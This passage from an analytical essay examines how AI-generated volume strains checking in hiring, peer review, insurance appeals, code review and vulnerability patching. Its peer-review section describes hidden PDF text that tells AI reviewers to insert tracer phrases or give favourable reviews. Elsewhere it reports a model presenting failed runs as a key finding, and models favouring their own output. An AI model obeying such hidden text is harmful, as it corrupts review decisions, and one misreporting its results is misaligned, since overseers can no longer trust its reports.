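Detectors have a weaker record on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower on these than on older test sets, and commercial detectors did better but still fell short of forensic analysts. Ordinary people were about 56% accurate across 56 studies pooled by Diel et al. (2024), which is little better than chance. Speed matters more for deepfakes than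 for essays, since a clerk on a video call with a fake executive can't wait for an analyst, though the clerk can hang up and call the executive's usual number.

### When applications become cheap to write

Employers used to learn something from a well-written application because it took effort. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that if good candidates find an effort easier than weak ones do, they are more likely to make it, and employers can treat the result as a signal of ability. Once AI makes the effort unnecessary for everyone, the signal should disappear.

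Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, workers had generally spent less time on the better-tailored ones.

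Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before AI and removed the signal entirely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, workers as a group were 4% worse off, and employers were slightly better off because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Those who lost out were mostly good workers, who on this site tend to have higher costs and so find it hard to compete on price. The real effects are probably smaller, since proposals may still carry some information.

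So applications became more polished but, if the simulation is right, hiring became worse. An AI detector would not help much, because an employer wants to know who can do the work, and a good programmer may well use AI to write a proposal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also studied Freelancer.com and found that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the site introduced its writing tool. Employers then gave more weight to applicants' work histories. They need no AI to do this, but work histories may be a poor replacement for tailored proposals, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

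### What AI readers prefer

An employer with too many applications might also have AI screen them. That saves time, but AI readers seem to prefer AI text. Laurito and colleagues (2025, summarised in *AI Research Briefs*) had language models choose between human and AI versions of 109 product descriptions and 100 scientific abstracts. GPT-4 chose the AI version 87–88% of the time for product descriptions and 77% for abstracts.

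Some of this may be reasonable, since an AI abstract could be clearer than the original. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a preference that is harder to defend. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. No model met that standard on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

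Such a model would be a poor judge of whether its work was ready to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of the same model might accept that finding as readily as the first.

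Newer models may not solve this. The 2024 study *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. Jinming Yang and colleagues later tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased and could be more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). An employer could avoid a model's preference for its own text by using a different model as the reader, but this might not remove a general preference for AI text.

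When employers use an AI model to screen CVs, applicants who write theirs with the same model could have a large advantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs were written by the model that screened them were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

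In the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, AI improved the essays, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used it were less likely to get in. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 details of each application, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point drop in the chance of admission, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. Without those adjustments the drop was 7.7 points per essay, so most of the gap came from other differences between applicants, and differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of the rest. The programme didn't use detectors, but staff seem to have recognised AI writing often enough to mark it down.

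Whether a person or an AI reads applications therefore affects how many are written with AI. If admissions staff mark AI essays down, applicants who know this have a reason to write their own, whereas an AI screener that prefers AI text gives them a reason to use AI, ideally the same model as the screener. An employer that adopts a screener to cope with a flood of AI applications may therefore receive even more of them, which raises the loop gain. The employer could avoid this by testing the screener on pairs of human and AI applications from equally good candidates, and correcting or abandoning it if it favours one kind.

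### Peer review

Volume is an even worse problem for scientific conferences. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AI-written papers may be part of the reason, although the field was growing quickly anyway. Other researchers have to review all these submissions, and many of them use AI to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram's developers that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026, a similar conference, were written entirely by AI.

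The best evidence on how AI use in peer review affects decisions comes from ICML 2026, because the organisers randomised the rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban on AI with a rule that let reviewers use it to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved a random 10% to the ban.

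The rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper written under different rules, those under the permissive rule were again longer but rated no higher.

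Reviewers often broke the rules. Pangram classed only 58.8% of a sample of reviews of the papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive rule, so the trial compared two levels of AI use about 22 percentage points apart. If using AI had raised a review's score by half a point, the average would have shifted by roughly 0.11, about ten times the difference Kim and colleagues observed. But an effect of a tenth of a point per review could have gone unnoticed.

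*The AI Review Lottery* (2025), an earlier study by Russo Latona and colleagues, concluded that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chance of acceptance. It was observational, so the ICML trial should count for more as evidence of a rule's overall effect. But neither ICML rule allowed AI to write whole reviews, so the trial can't show what would happen if a rule did.

In an anonymous survey, reviewers who used AI said it saved them time and improved their reviews. The time saving is plausible and seems to be the main gain. Authors received longer reviews, but the decisions did not change.

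AI might help more as an extra reader. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which organisers planted a flaw in a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, AI gave reviewers feedback on their drafts. Of those who received it, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. This is better evidence of improvement than anything in the ICML trial, although it concerns the quality of reviews rather than of decisions.

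ICML also caught rule-breakers without an AI detector, by hiding text in each PDF under the ban. The text instructed any AI that read it to include two phrases chosen at random from about 170,000. The organisers then searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked each match. The chance of even one false accusation in some 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. The search flagged only 1.5% of the reviews, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. The method could catch only reviewers who uploaded the PDF to an AI and left the phrases in.

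The conference rejected 497 papers for the violations it did find. Authors have also used hidden text to tell AI reviewers to give favourable reviews, so organisers also have to screen submissions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) calls this process "adversarial co-evolution". Organisers could avoid part of it by keeping human reviewers, who don't follow hidden instructions, but they would need enough of them to review 24,661 papers.

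### Insurance claims and appeals

American health insurers could refuse claims in bulk before language models were available. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Cigna said the program did not use AI.

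Appealing takes patients far longer than 1.2 seconds, and few do it. The health-policy organisation KFF found that in 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

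Services such as Fight Health Insurance use AI to draft appeal letters to health insurers. If such services raised the appeal rate to 50%, insurers would receive 1.6 million appeals a year instead of about 370,000 and would have a strong reason to read them with AI. Unlike longer conference reviews, the extra appeals would probably do some good, because some patients would get treatment that an insurer had wrongly refused. A smaller share of appeals would probably succeed, since people with the strongest cases are already more likely to appeal.

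KFF's figures come from a time when few patients had AI to write their appeals, so they can't show whether AI has improved the outcome. Insurers do seem to have more control over this loop than a bank has over its attackers, because an insurer that expects to reverse four out of five contested refusals could receive fewer appeals by refusing less.

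## Does AI-written code need AI to review it?

A software team has even more control over its reviewing load than an insurer has over its appeals, because it writes the code it reviews. Its reviews also leave logs, so researchers can both measure how reviewers are coping and ask them.

### What code review is for

Programmers review each other's code partly to find faults. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, list several other aims, including better code, shared ownership and keeping the team aware of what its members are changing. For example, a programmer who reviewed the payment code last month has some chance of repairing it while its author is on holiday.

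Review also makes a second person accountable for each change. Debian, a volunteer project that builds an operating system, and OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, require a human to review every pull request, partly for this reason. A few firms instead forbid human review.

Even an AI reviewer that found every fault would do only part of the job. Newman and colleagues cite research in which AI review tools weakened a team's collective accountability, partly because programmers had less contact with each other. In an analysis that Willison (2026) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor named three bottlenecks in software engineering as a whole: deciding what to build, verifying and answering for the result, and the deep understanding that both of these require.

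Not every project needs this much review. Osmani contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can skip most reviewing, however much code an agent writes, because nobody else has to rely on the code or repair it.

### Much more code, slightly more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured what happened when companies adopted coding agents. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code changes, calendars, AI tool use, and Jira, a program where teams log tasks ("issues") and larger projects ("epics").

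The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and is writing 50% more code by September, while a firm that won't adopt them until the following year writes 20% more over the same months. The second firm's increase shows roughly what would have happened without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is the other 30 percentage points.

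This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm spends on legal approval, security checks and pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that expects a busy year might speed up legal approval. The design also attributes to the agents any changes that firms make in response to them, such as tightening their review rules.

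Chen and Stratton have revised the paper as more data came in. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) gives the August version's detailed results on code review. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the November version's results.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
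| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time (August) or time to approval (November) | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved Jira issues | small rise, not significant | +14%, borderline |

These are the effects of agents. Coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, and neither increase was statistically significant.

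A team resolves an issue only once the code is running in the product, so resolved issues are a better measure of output than lines of code. But counting them would understate output if each issue had become larger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had grown.

The two versions differ on finished work. The August estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%, while the November estimate is 13.7%. The November data include five more months of newer agents and a somewhat different set of firms, and either could explain the change. So it's no longer safe to cite this research as showing that agents produce no extra finished work. The November figures suggest that finished work rose a little under a third as much as code did.

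*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI tools had raised their commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Slow review may be part of the reason, but some of the extra commits may also have been trivial or belonged to projects that nobody meant to release.

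### Why reviews take longer

More pull requests would lengthen the review queue even if their quality stayed the same. In the August data, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes also rose, from about 13% to 25%. A team that used to submit 100 pull requests a month would have had about 13 sent back. With 23% more pull requests and the higher rate, it would have about 31 out of 123 sent back, or 2.4 times as many.

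Pull requests did not get significantly larger, so Pipeline Mag concludes that the drafts got worse and that adding reviewers, human or AI, addresses the wrong problem. In Chen and Stratton's own model, AI can lower the quality of drafts while increasing their number, and better review cannot fully make up for that.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer at one firm told Chen and Stratton that the firm had required senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week, so changes would wait in a queue even if the agent's code were excellent.

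Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 programmers at a large software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026. About 9% of those invited gave usable responses, 2,590 in total. People with strong feelings about code review were probably more likely to answer.

The answers on quality were mixed. Of the developers who could compare reviewing before and after AI, 40% said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often and 26% said less often. Almost half said authors were more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said this happened less often. But developers reported no significant difference in how often code broke the team's conventions, lacked evidence of testing or contained problems the author should have caught.

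If those answers are right, agents have made code harder to judge, though not worse in every respect. The code looks correct, and the person who submitted it may not know why it works. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

The two studies differ on pull request size. In the survey, 60% said they saw overly large pull requests more often and 13% said less often, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. Reviewers may remember the very large pull requests and forget the rest, or the surveyed company may be different. If pull requests are growing there, limiting their size could solve part of the problem.

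### Who does the extra reviewing

At most firms in Chen and Stratton's data, people seem to have done most of the code review. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version of their paper that labour spent on coding fell by 23% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on reviewing rose by 43%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, each line seems to have received about as much human review as before.

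In the queueing model, a team with almost no slack would have had a much longer delay than these firms did, so the firms evidently had some slack or created it by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. They don't seem to have cut many jobs. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but they are too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs.

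Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly, which is evidence against widespread rubber-stamping. But a firm that pays for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and Jira bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages.

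Reviewers themselves are less confident. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said they now more often review code less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often. Both findings could be true if reviewers spend as much time per line as before but need more time to understand code that its author can't explain.

Nearly 80% of firms in the August data had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. If Chen and Stratton's count includes these comments, AI could account for most of the 35% rise in comments per pull request, and human reviewers may not be writing many more comments than before.

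However, records of comments miss much of what AI does in review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had personally used AI for review. Among those asked how they used it, 23% let it post comments automatically, while 79% had it help them understand a pull request, which leaves no trace on the code-hosting site. The site would then show a human review, even if the reviewer had read little except the AI's explanation.

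The result was different at the company that He and colleagues studied, where management had ordered staff to double their output. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the reviewing load grew in step with output, and AI review largely replaced human review. This fits the idea that people can absorb an increase of a third but not a doubling. But this is only one company, and managers who order staff to double their output with AI may also be unusually willing to let AI review it.

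### Does AI review help people keep up?

Most developers who use AI review think it helps. In the survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Reviews were faster with AI for 68% and slower for 11%, by their own account. Yet 56% of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier.

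Newman and colleagues tested whether AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. They measured whether developers had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI-generated comments, and how often each happened. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI coding arrived. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

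AI review can help developers even if those who use it report more difficulty with reviews than those who don't. Suppose developers with few reviews rate their difficulty at 2 out of 5 and don't use AI. Those with many reviews would rate it at 4, but using AI brings it down to 3. A survey would find more difficulty among AI users, although AI had helped them all. One interviewee described writing a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day.

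Few developers could serve as a comparison, also, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. Even someone who never uses it may benefit from a colleague's AI-generated comments, or waste time on them. To measure the effect properly, a company could introduce AI review to randomly chosen teams first and compare their queues with those of the other teams.

Even if AI makes each review faster, the queue may not shrink, because developers can respond by submitting more code. *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* describes something like this from the company's own use of Bugbot, an AI reviewer. Developers who adopted it more than doubled their pull requests, and reviewers asked for changes 39% less often. But pull requests took longer to complete, which Jellyfish attributes to greater competition for human reviewers' attention.

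When AI reviews code, authors submit more pull requests, and the people who must approve them become a bottleneck. The doubling in pull requests probably exaggerates the growth in work, however, because Bugbot users' pull requests were 82% smaller than those of non-users. If their pull requests were previously the same size as everyone else's, twice as many at 18% of the size would contain only 36% as much code. Some of the gain may be the same work split into smaller pieces, which is still useful because small changes are easier to review.

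### What AI reviewers miss

Of the developers surveyed, 54% said that AI comments missed at least one important issue in a pull request at least half the time. Human reviewers would often miss one too. But developers also complained of errors that a careful colleague would make less often: 42% said AI comments were nitpicking at least half the time, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often.

A common cause is that an AI reviewer can identify what a change does but may lack information about what the author wanted or why the team built the surrounding code as it did. Interviewees saw this most in large, old codebases that mix new and outdated patterns. An AI may treat the outdated pattern as the one to copy.

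Missing intent is a harder problem because code can work perfectly and still be unwanted. One interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include a piece of code, and often hears that they didn't. An AI reviewer might approve such code because it is well written, leaving the team to maintain a feature nobody asked for.

Teams can supply some of the missing information. One manager asks programmers to include a plan with each change to explain its design and purpose, so that reviewers can compare the code with what the programmer intended. Others write down the codebase's unwritten rules for AI to use, but one interviewee found that agents then enforced decisions the team had never meant to be strict.

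Another weakness is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would miss 20% of those, so 4% of all faults would get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed, 16% would get past both, which is only slightly better than the 20% that get past one reviewer.

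The survey doesn't show how much AI reviewers' errors overlap. Developers rated multiple agents or repeated passes among the more useful ways to improve AI review, which suggests that the extra passes find something. Interviewees also said that different agents sometimes reported the same issues, but two excellent reviewers would often do that too, so it isn't evidence of shared blind spots. Such evidence would have to come from the faults that both reviewers miss, which a team discovers only later, if at all.

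Researchers often judge AI reviewers by whether programmers act on their comments. RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?* describes a study at the electronics company Beko, where 238 developers used a reviewer based on GPT-4 and acted on 73.8% of its comments. GPT-4 is much older than the models now available.

So the tool was probably useful, but programmers can also act on bad advice. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study had seen AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense, and had seen programmers introduce new problems by following them. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in pull requests, randomly assign some of the requests to an AI reviewer, and count how many faults reached the finished product.

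AI review may also change what people contribute. In the survey, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and interviewees partly credited AI with clearing away small errors. This division of labour is sensible if people still read enough of the code to judge its design. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Overreliance was also the only major problem with AI review for which developers offered no helpful remedy.

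Knowledge sharing seems to have suffered as well. About 62% said that reviewing felt less like mentoring than it used to, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a go-between for the code authors' AI models, passing on comments that no junior engineer would learn from. Opinions were more divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% saying it had and 38% disagreeing.

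### What reviewers found useful

Newman and colleagues also asked developers which changes to their team's working practices had helped most. Respondents chose up to two changes that they had used or seen others use.

| Change | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what a change is for | 36% | 26% |
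| Teams write down unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| More people or hours for reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| A limit on the size or complexity of pull requests | 18% | 11% |
| Training in code review | 12% | 10% |

Only about a third of respondents who had seen people or hours added put that in their top two, compared with roughly two-thirds for having authors review their own code first. Training did best, at more than four-fifths, but few respondents had any experience of it, and those who had seen only one or two approaches had little to choose between. These figures also reflect opinions about what helped, not measurements of shorter queues or fewer bugs.

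Most of the popular changes shift work back to the author, which makes sense if the main problem is drafts that authors don't understand, but they don't necessarily reduce the amount of AI work. Many teams now have an AI reviewer check code before any person sees it, and 69% of those asked about AI review had seen or used such a step. The loop continues in these teams, but its intermediate rounds no longer take up a colleague's time.

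### Volume, for part of the job

People can review AI-written code, and they still do much of the reviewing. They are often better than AI at judging whether a change is what the team wanted. If a team wants a person to be answerable, an AI reviewer can't meet that need.

The volume of code is a better argument for AI review. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. If the amount of code tripled and developers read it with the same care, they would need 18 to 30 hours, which is possible but would leave little time for anything else. If it grew tenfold, they would need 60 to 100 hours, so the team would have to read less, produce less code or use AI to review it.

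Hiring would help only slowly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data. A newcomer can start commenting on their first day, but may take months to learn to recognise changes that will break something elsewhere. AI reviewers often lack this knowledge of the code too, so they relieve the shortage of readers more than the shortage of people who understand the system.

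Firms could gain a lot by speeding up review. Chen and Stratton's November model projects that if review stayed at its current pace, software output would rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off. If review sped up as fast as coding, output would rise by 341%, to 2.8 times the level in the slower scenario. A five-year projection is unreliable for a technology that changes every few months, but it suggests how strong the pressure on reviewers could become.

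The projection doesn't require AI to review the code. Better tests, smaller changes and, for some code, proof checkers could all make review faster. Woodruff is concerned that a firm could also get faster approvals by letting more changes through unread, and that a chart of approval times would look the same in both cases.

At most of Chen and Stratton's firms, people absorbed the extra work, so advocates of AI review can claim at most that it would cost less. The argument that there is too much code for people to review becomes convincing when output doubles or triples, and then mainly for the first search for faults. Reviews rarely need to be faster than people can manage. Many developers feel pressure to review faster, but it comes from colleagues and managers who want a change merged and can usually wait another day. The main exception is a fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already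 exploiting, because a longer review leaves the system exposed for longer.

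## Do AI-assisted attacks need AI defence?

AI now makes it much easier to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers could exploit. This helps both attackers and the people trying to fix the flaws.

Dealing with a vulnerability takes four steps:

1. Someone finds it.
2. The software's maintainers triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real and how much it matters.
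3. They write a fix, or patch, and announce it.
4. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

Attackers can use the same AI tools as defenders. They may find a software flaw first, or learn of it from its announcement and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. A hurried patch may also contain new flaws, and attackers will look for ways round any new defence, so the process can start again.

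Triage is a checking need, which maintainers can reduce by accepting fewer reports or requiring better ones, while staying ahead of attackers is a contest need.

### The flood of 2026

A shared list records publicly known vulnerabilities as entries called CVEs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the list gained more than 100,000 entries between January and 13 November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Both counts already exceed the 96,000 that experts projected in September for the whole year (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

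Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. That is an estimate, because people who report flaws often don't say how they found them. By the middle of the year, researchers had linked only 1,061 CVEs to AI, about 3% of those published in the first half. But it is hard to explain such a sudden rise any other way. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year, and the worldwide total then more than doubled in less than a year.

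The increase has affected large software projects. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's equipment. It had about 500 CVEs per release for several years, but version 7.2 had more than 1,500, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The kernel's maintainers used to receive two or three reports a week and now receive five to ten a day. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable."

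Most of the Linux flaws are minor or affect obsolete code. The maintainers dealt with dozens of them by deleting old drivers and a disused subsystem instead of fixing the code.

In November, Torvalds saw signs that the surge in Linux patches had peaked. Days later, a British newspaper quoted Jason Clinton, a deputy head of security at Anthropic, warning that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Both could be right, Torvalds about Linux and Clinton about other software, because researchers have searched Linux unusually hard for flaws and many other programs have not had the same attention.

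Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. AI created that need, and the bank met it by hiring people, although the contractors may well have used AI too. Few organisations could do the same. If 100 companies each wanted 1,000 contractors, they would be bidding for 100,000 people with the right skills, and a small hospital would probably be unable to hire any.

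Patching also has risks. In the week before 18 November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler, citing The Wall Street Journal, write that this suggests the rush to patch is breaking things. The attribution is weak, because they quote none of the five organisations as blaming a patch, and large computer systems also fail when there is no rush to patch.

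The explanation is still plausible. If one patch in 200 breaks something, a company that installs 100 patches a month will have a failure about every two months. One that installs 400 will have about two a month, or more if it cuts back on testing to keep up.

### Faster finding, slower installing

AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities much more than triaging them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its models to secure their software. By July, it had reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, but only 126 had become CVEs (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Some of the rest are presumably duplicates or mistakes, and others are waiting for someone to examine them.

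The Microsoft and Linux totals show that maintainers are also writing many more patches, probably in part because developers now use AI to write so much of their code.

Organisations are taking longer to install patches. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32, according to Tenable (2026). Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports from the same study that organisations had 45% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than a year earlier, and that they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%.

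If the 45% increase also applies to CISA's list, organisations fixed about as many vulnerabilities as before. They used to fix 38 out of every 100, and 26% of 145 is also about 38. Their capacity seems to have stayed the same while the work grew, as in the queueing model when arrivals exceed the service rate. Most of Verizon's data must predate the flood of 2026, so the backlog has probably grown since.

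AI can help an organisation find the affected machines and test a patch, but a hospital still has to find a convenient time to restart its servers. Some of the delay also comes from how organisations set priorities. In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days. An agency identifies these by checking whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Someone with a good inventory of the agency's systems can check most of this without AI.

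### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Estimates of attackers' speed vary widely because researchers measure different things. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects figures from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, for the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. VulnCheck measures the time between the publication of a CVE and the first evidence of exploitation, most recently in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*.

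| Median time | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| From patch to first attack (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018–19 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| From publication to evidence of attack (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| To install a patch (Verizon) | 32 days in the previous study | 43 days in the 2026 study |

A negative time means attackers were exploiting the typical flaw before a patch existed. VulnCheck's times are probably longer because its figures include many flaws that attackers first exploited long after publication.

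Mandiant's measure had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, when AI could do little hacking. So 58 days of the 70-day decline came too early for AI to be a likely cause.

VulnCheck's shorter median isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either, because an increase in early attacks can't explain it. The number of flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, although many more flaws were available. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

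Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and that share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. They exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. This is mildly surprising, since half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, according to Google data in Markovic (2026), *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. But with only 14 exploited flaws in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8% and 2.2%. Many of the 1,061 were also new, so attackers had not had long to use them.

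The number can rise even when the share is low. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 for the year by mid-November. If it counted both totals the same way, the monthly average rose from about 80 in the first half to more than 190 since then. Google, which uses a narrower definition, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

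Google attributes the increase mostly to attackers' rapid use of flaws that already have patches. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to discover new flaws. They call this only a possibility because their evidence on attackers' methods is incomplete.

### The argument for AI defence

People who say that only AI can stop AI-assisted attacks usually reason as follows:

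1. AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw within days or hours, and move through a network within minutes.
2. People take weeks to install patches and often hours to respond to a break-in.
3. Hiring more people won't help enough, because each of them still needs time to notice, decide and act.
4. Defenders must therefore hand these jobs to AI.

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a good case for the first step, that AI agents now rival elite hackers and can work at machine speed worldwide. It is useful because much of the other writing on the subject comes from companies with something to sell. Mitiga's *Machine Speed Won*, for instance, gives its chief marketing officer's view of where the company's product fits. After discussing the Verizon figures, Tenable recommends an "AI-driven approach" of the kind it sells.

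*Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, argues that faster patching can't close the gap. In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, leaked before a patch was ready. Attempts to exploit them began four days before the public announcement. No team could have installed a patch in time, however many engineers or AI agents it had.

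Ezra and Zhang conclude that organisations need products that protect systems while they remain unpatched, and they see six "generational opportunities" in this area. They have an obvious interest as investors, but their PHP example is fair. It also undermines the fourth step of the argument, because an AI agent that installs patches instantly would have been as helpless as a person.

### Hutchins's objection

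Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attackers have been moving at machine speed for decades, and that the defences that stop them don't require AI. As a worm, WannaCry spread from computer to computer on its own, locking the files on infected machines and demanding payment.

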